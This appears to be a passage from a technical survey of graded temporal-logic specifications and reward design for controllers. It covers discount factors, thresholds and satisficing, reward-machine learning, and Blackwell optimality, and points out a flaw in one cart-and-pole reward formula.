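Grades are ordinal if only their order has meaning, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences matter too. Ordinal grades are enough for worst-case model checking and synthesis, because rescaling them without changing their order doesn't change which controller is best. Optimizing the expected grade requires cardinal grades. Adding the same constant to every grade or multiplying every grade by a positive constant still doesn't affect which controller is best, but other rescalings can change it.

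The constant in the request formula has a cardinal meaning. It is the probability of prompt service at which the designer would be indifferent between the two servers. Decision theorists use this kind of comparison, called a standard gamble, to measure preferences. But a designer who writes ½ because late service seems "half as good" has probably not made that comparison.

Discounted LTL has the same problem. Gλ good orders traces the same way for every λ, but changing λ can change the order of policies by expected grade. Suppose one policy always has its first fault at position 100, while another has a fault at position 0 half the time and otherwise never has one. The first policy has the higher expected grade with λ = 0.99 (0.63 against 0.5) but the lower one with λ = 0.999 (0.10 against 0.5).

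### Grading the propositions

In Adalat and Belardinelli's reward monitors, the grades come from the propositions, so the designer has to write a formula for each proposition. In the cart-and-pole task, the cart should reach position 2 on a track that ends at 2.4. The Boolean proposition "reach_goal" is true when the cart is within 0.1 of the goal. The graded version is the cart's position divided by 2, or 0 if the position is at most 0.01.

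As printed, this ratio has no upper limit. At position 2.3 it is 1.15, although grades should not exceed 1 and the Boolean proposition is false there. The goal formula has weight 2, so it contributes 2.3 per step at that position but only 2 at the goal. An agent that maximised this reward would drive past the goal towards the end of the track. The measure of task completion uses the same ratio, so it would not reveal the error. The agents' average completion of 33% suggests that they rarely got that far. The handwritten reward avoids the problem by measuring the distance to the goal from either side.

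The range over which a grade falls from 1 to 0 also acts as an implicit weight. "Balanced" has weight 4 and falls from 1 to 0 as the pole tilts by 12 degrees. Increasing the worst tilt so far by 1.2 degrees therefore lowers the score by 0.4 per step, as much as stopping 0.4 units further from the goal. If the grade reached 0 at 24 degrees instead, the same extra tilt would lower the score by half as much.

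In the Bipedal Walker task, a robot has to reach the end of a course. One of the task's two propositions, "smooth", has value 1 at a speed of about 1 metre per second and falls to 0 on either side, so a robot that walks twice as fast gets the same grade as one that stands still.

These formulas could reward behaviour the designer did not want, but the reported results do not show an agent exploiting them. The closest case is the problem mentioned earlier, that distance grades can draw an agent towards dead ends. In Cliff Walking, for example, an agent must reach a goal in the bottom right corner without stepping onto the hazardous tiles along the bottom, and many of the highest distance grades are around those tiles.

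### What a threshold discards

A threshold turns a grade back into a pass or fail. With λ = 0.9999 and a threshold of 0.99, the bad-start and rare-fault traces both pass, although the rare-fault trace falls short of 1 by ten times as much. Requiring a controller only to meet the threshold therefore doesn't favour the better trace.

Expected grades and pass rates can also favour different policies. Suppose one robot has a robustness score of 2 on half its runs and −0.1 on the rest, while another always scores 0.2. The first has the higher average, 0.95, but violates its specification half the time. Reporting both measures is therefore useful, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. Their agents, which learned from an automaton that tracks the relevant history, did better on both than agents trained with earlier robustness-based rewards.

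A threshold can be easier to justify than a discount factor. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi point out in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) that a threshold may come from a physical limit such as battery life. If a robot only has to finish before its battery runs out, requiring the lowest possible consumption excludes many usable solutions. Bansal et al. call the search for a good-enough strategy satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon.

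Verdicts can also depend less on λ than rankings do. The rare-fault trace passes a threshold of 0.99 for every λ, because its value stays above 0.99 even as it falls towards that limit when λ approaches 1.

### What satisficing gains

Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi study games in which a controller must keep a discounted sum on the required side of a threshold whatever its opponent does. They build an automaton that tracks the gap between the sum so far and the threshold. As in determinisation, only finitely many gaps matter if 1/λ is a whole number. The controller then has to reach or avoid certain states in a larger graph, which can be solved in time linear in its size.

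Value iteration, the standard method for finding the optimum, may need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states. In tests on about 290 games with λ = ½, value iteration solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the automaton method solved games with more than 50,000.

Satisficing also combines well with temporal requirements. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with a rewarding state and a costly state that the controller must visit infinitely often. No strategy is optimal, because postponing the first costly visit always raises the discounted sum. With λ = ½ and rewards of 1 and −1, the sum can come as close to 2 as desired. A threshold of 1.9 makes the problem solvable, since visiting the costly state at every sixth step gives 1.94. But as in the inspection example, the threshold also accepts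 much rarer visits.

The exact method requires a discount factor λ of at most ½. In the 2022 paper's main example, a robot collects groceries while keeping its distance from a person. When λ is ½ or less, the robot takes immediate rewards and lets the person trap it, but with a larger λ it looks further ahead and can avoid the trap.

To allow larger factors, Bansal and colleagues round the gaps down. Any strategy their algorithm finds meets the threshold, but the algorithm can miss strategies that exceed it only slightly. They tested factors of ⅔, ⅘ and 8/9 on 27 problems with up to about 60,000 states and solved almost all of them. Raising the factor from 8/9 to 128/129 (about 0.992) would multiply the bound on the automaton's size by 256.

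### Finding constants from graded examples

Designers may find it easier to grade a few example traces than to choose constants. In *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, by Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, the designer writes an LTL[F] formula with variables in place of some constants and gives each example a grade or a range of grades. An algorithm then looks for constants that produce those grades.

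In one of their examples, a server should ideally acknowledge a request at both of the next two steps, but one acknowledgement is acceptable:

G (req → ((X ack ∧ XX ack) ∨ ◇¾ (◇x X ack ∨ ◇y XX ack))).

The designer gives a grade of ¾ to a trace with only the earlier acknowledgement, and a grade between ⅓ and ½ to a trace with only the later one. The first example requires x = 1, but the second only narrows y to the range from 4/9 to ⅔.

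Finding suitable constants is NP-hard in general. It takes polynomial time if there is only one example and each variable appears once. For several examples, the paper's heuristic solves each one separately, then takes the minimum, maximum or average of the resulting constants.

| Formula | Examples | Matched by the heuristic | Most that any constants match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
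| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 6 |

Almagor and colleagues conclude that the heuristic performs very well compared to the optimum, but on the fifth formula, a specification for a traffic light, it matched only two examples when six were possible. The last column shows that no choice of constants matched all the examples for any of the five formulas, so the structure of each formula ruled out some of the requested grades.

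The heuristic does better if near misses count. Its best constants were off by 0.03 to 0.17 on average, and random constants by 0.10 to 0.35. Results were mixed on examples held back from the search. The average error for the second formula was 0.47 on those examples, worse than the 0.32 for random constants on the full set.

The designer also has to place the variables correctly. For example, multiplying a less important conjunct by ¾ caps the whole conjunction at ¾, even on a perfect trace. The paper gives rewriting rules that avoid this.

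### Learning from comparisons

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents Remap, an algorithm that learns an entire reward machine from a teacher who compares pairs of label sequences. Remap represents the unknown rewards as variables, merges two variables when the teacher reports a tie, and uses a constraint solver to find numbers that fit all the answers. It then proposes a machine, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a sequence on which it is wrong, together with the correct reward.

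With a consistent teacher, Remap always finds the smallest correct machine. It needs at most n + k − 1 proposals if that machine has n states and k possible rewards. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on 14 grid-world tasks with simulated teachers that knew the true machine. Remap needed about 0.21 N ln N comparisons for N different sequences, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 sequences, whereas asking for each sequence's reward directly would take 1,000 questions. The argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than assigning numbers, but these tests involved no people.

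In Remap, the learner gets cardinal reward values from the teacher's corrections, not from the ordinal preferences, which show only that one reward is higher than another. It is also given the possible rewards in advance. To infer the size of the differences from preferences alone, a learner would need comparisons between gambles, like the choice between the two servers.

The teacher also compares the last reward that the machine emits on each sequence, not the total. People asked which of two behaviours is better would probably judge each behaviour as a whole instead of comparing the final rewards.

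### Checking a range of discount factors

A designer who can't justify a single λ can check which conclusions hold across a plausible range. Among the three traces, the best one changes between λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9999, but the rare-fault trace is never the worst for any λ. Testing only a few values can mislead, since a check at just 0.99 and 0.9999 would miss the values at which the rare-fault trace ranks first.

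For decision processes with finitely many states and actions, it is possible in principle to compute exactly how the optimal policy depends on the discount factor λ. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain that the value of a fixed memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in λ, so the order of two such policies from a given state can change only finitely many times as λ varies. An existing algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals on which one policy stays optimal, but it has no known bound on its running time, and Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no available implementation.

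If no discount factor is natural, they suggest looking for a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every λ close enough to 1. Such a policy always exists in these processes, and they prove that when λ is above some value, every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Among the three traces, this criterion selects the one with the bad start, which is reasonable only if the device will run for a very long time.

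The required discount factor λ may also be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples in which 1/(1 − λ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3) for n states. With 60 states, that is about a million, so λ must be about 0.999999. Common algorithms take longer as 1/(1 − λ) grows, so choosing a λ so close to 1 may be impractical.

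### Doing without cardinal numbers

Robust LTL avoids constants by giving each trace one of five ordered values. This ordering is enough for comparing traces and for synthesis against a worst-case environment, but often not for comparing policies that produce several traces at random.

Suppose one policy always produces the rare-fault trace, while another produces the bad start or the late collapse with equal probability. Robust LTL ranks the bad start highest and the late collapse lowest, so the second policy is more likely to reach the value 0111 and the first is more likely to reach 0011. The order alone does not determine which policy is better. The designer can choose one of the five values and maximise the probability of reaching it, but the chosen value is again a threshold, and here it determines which policy is preferred.
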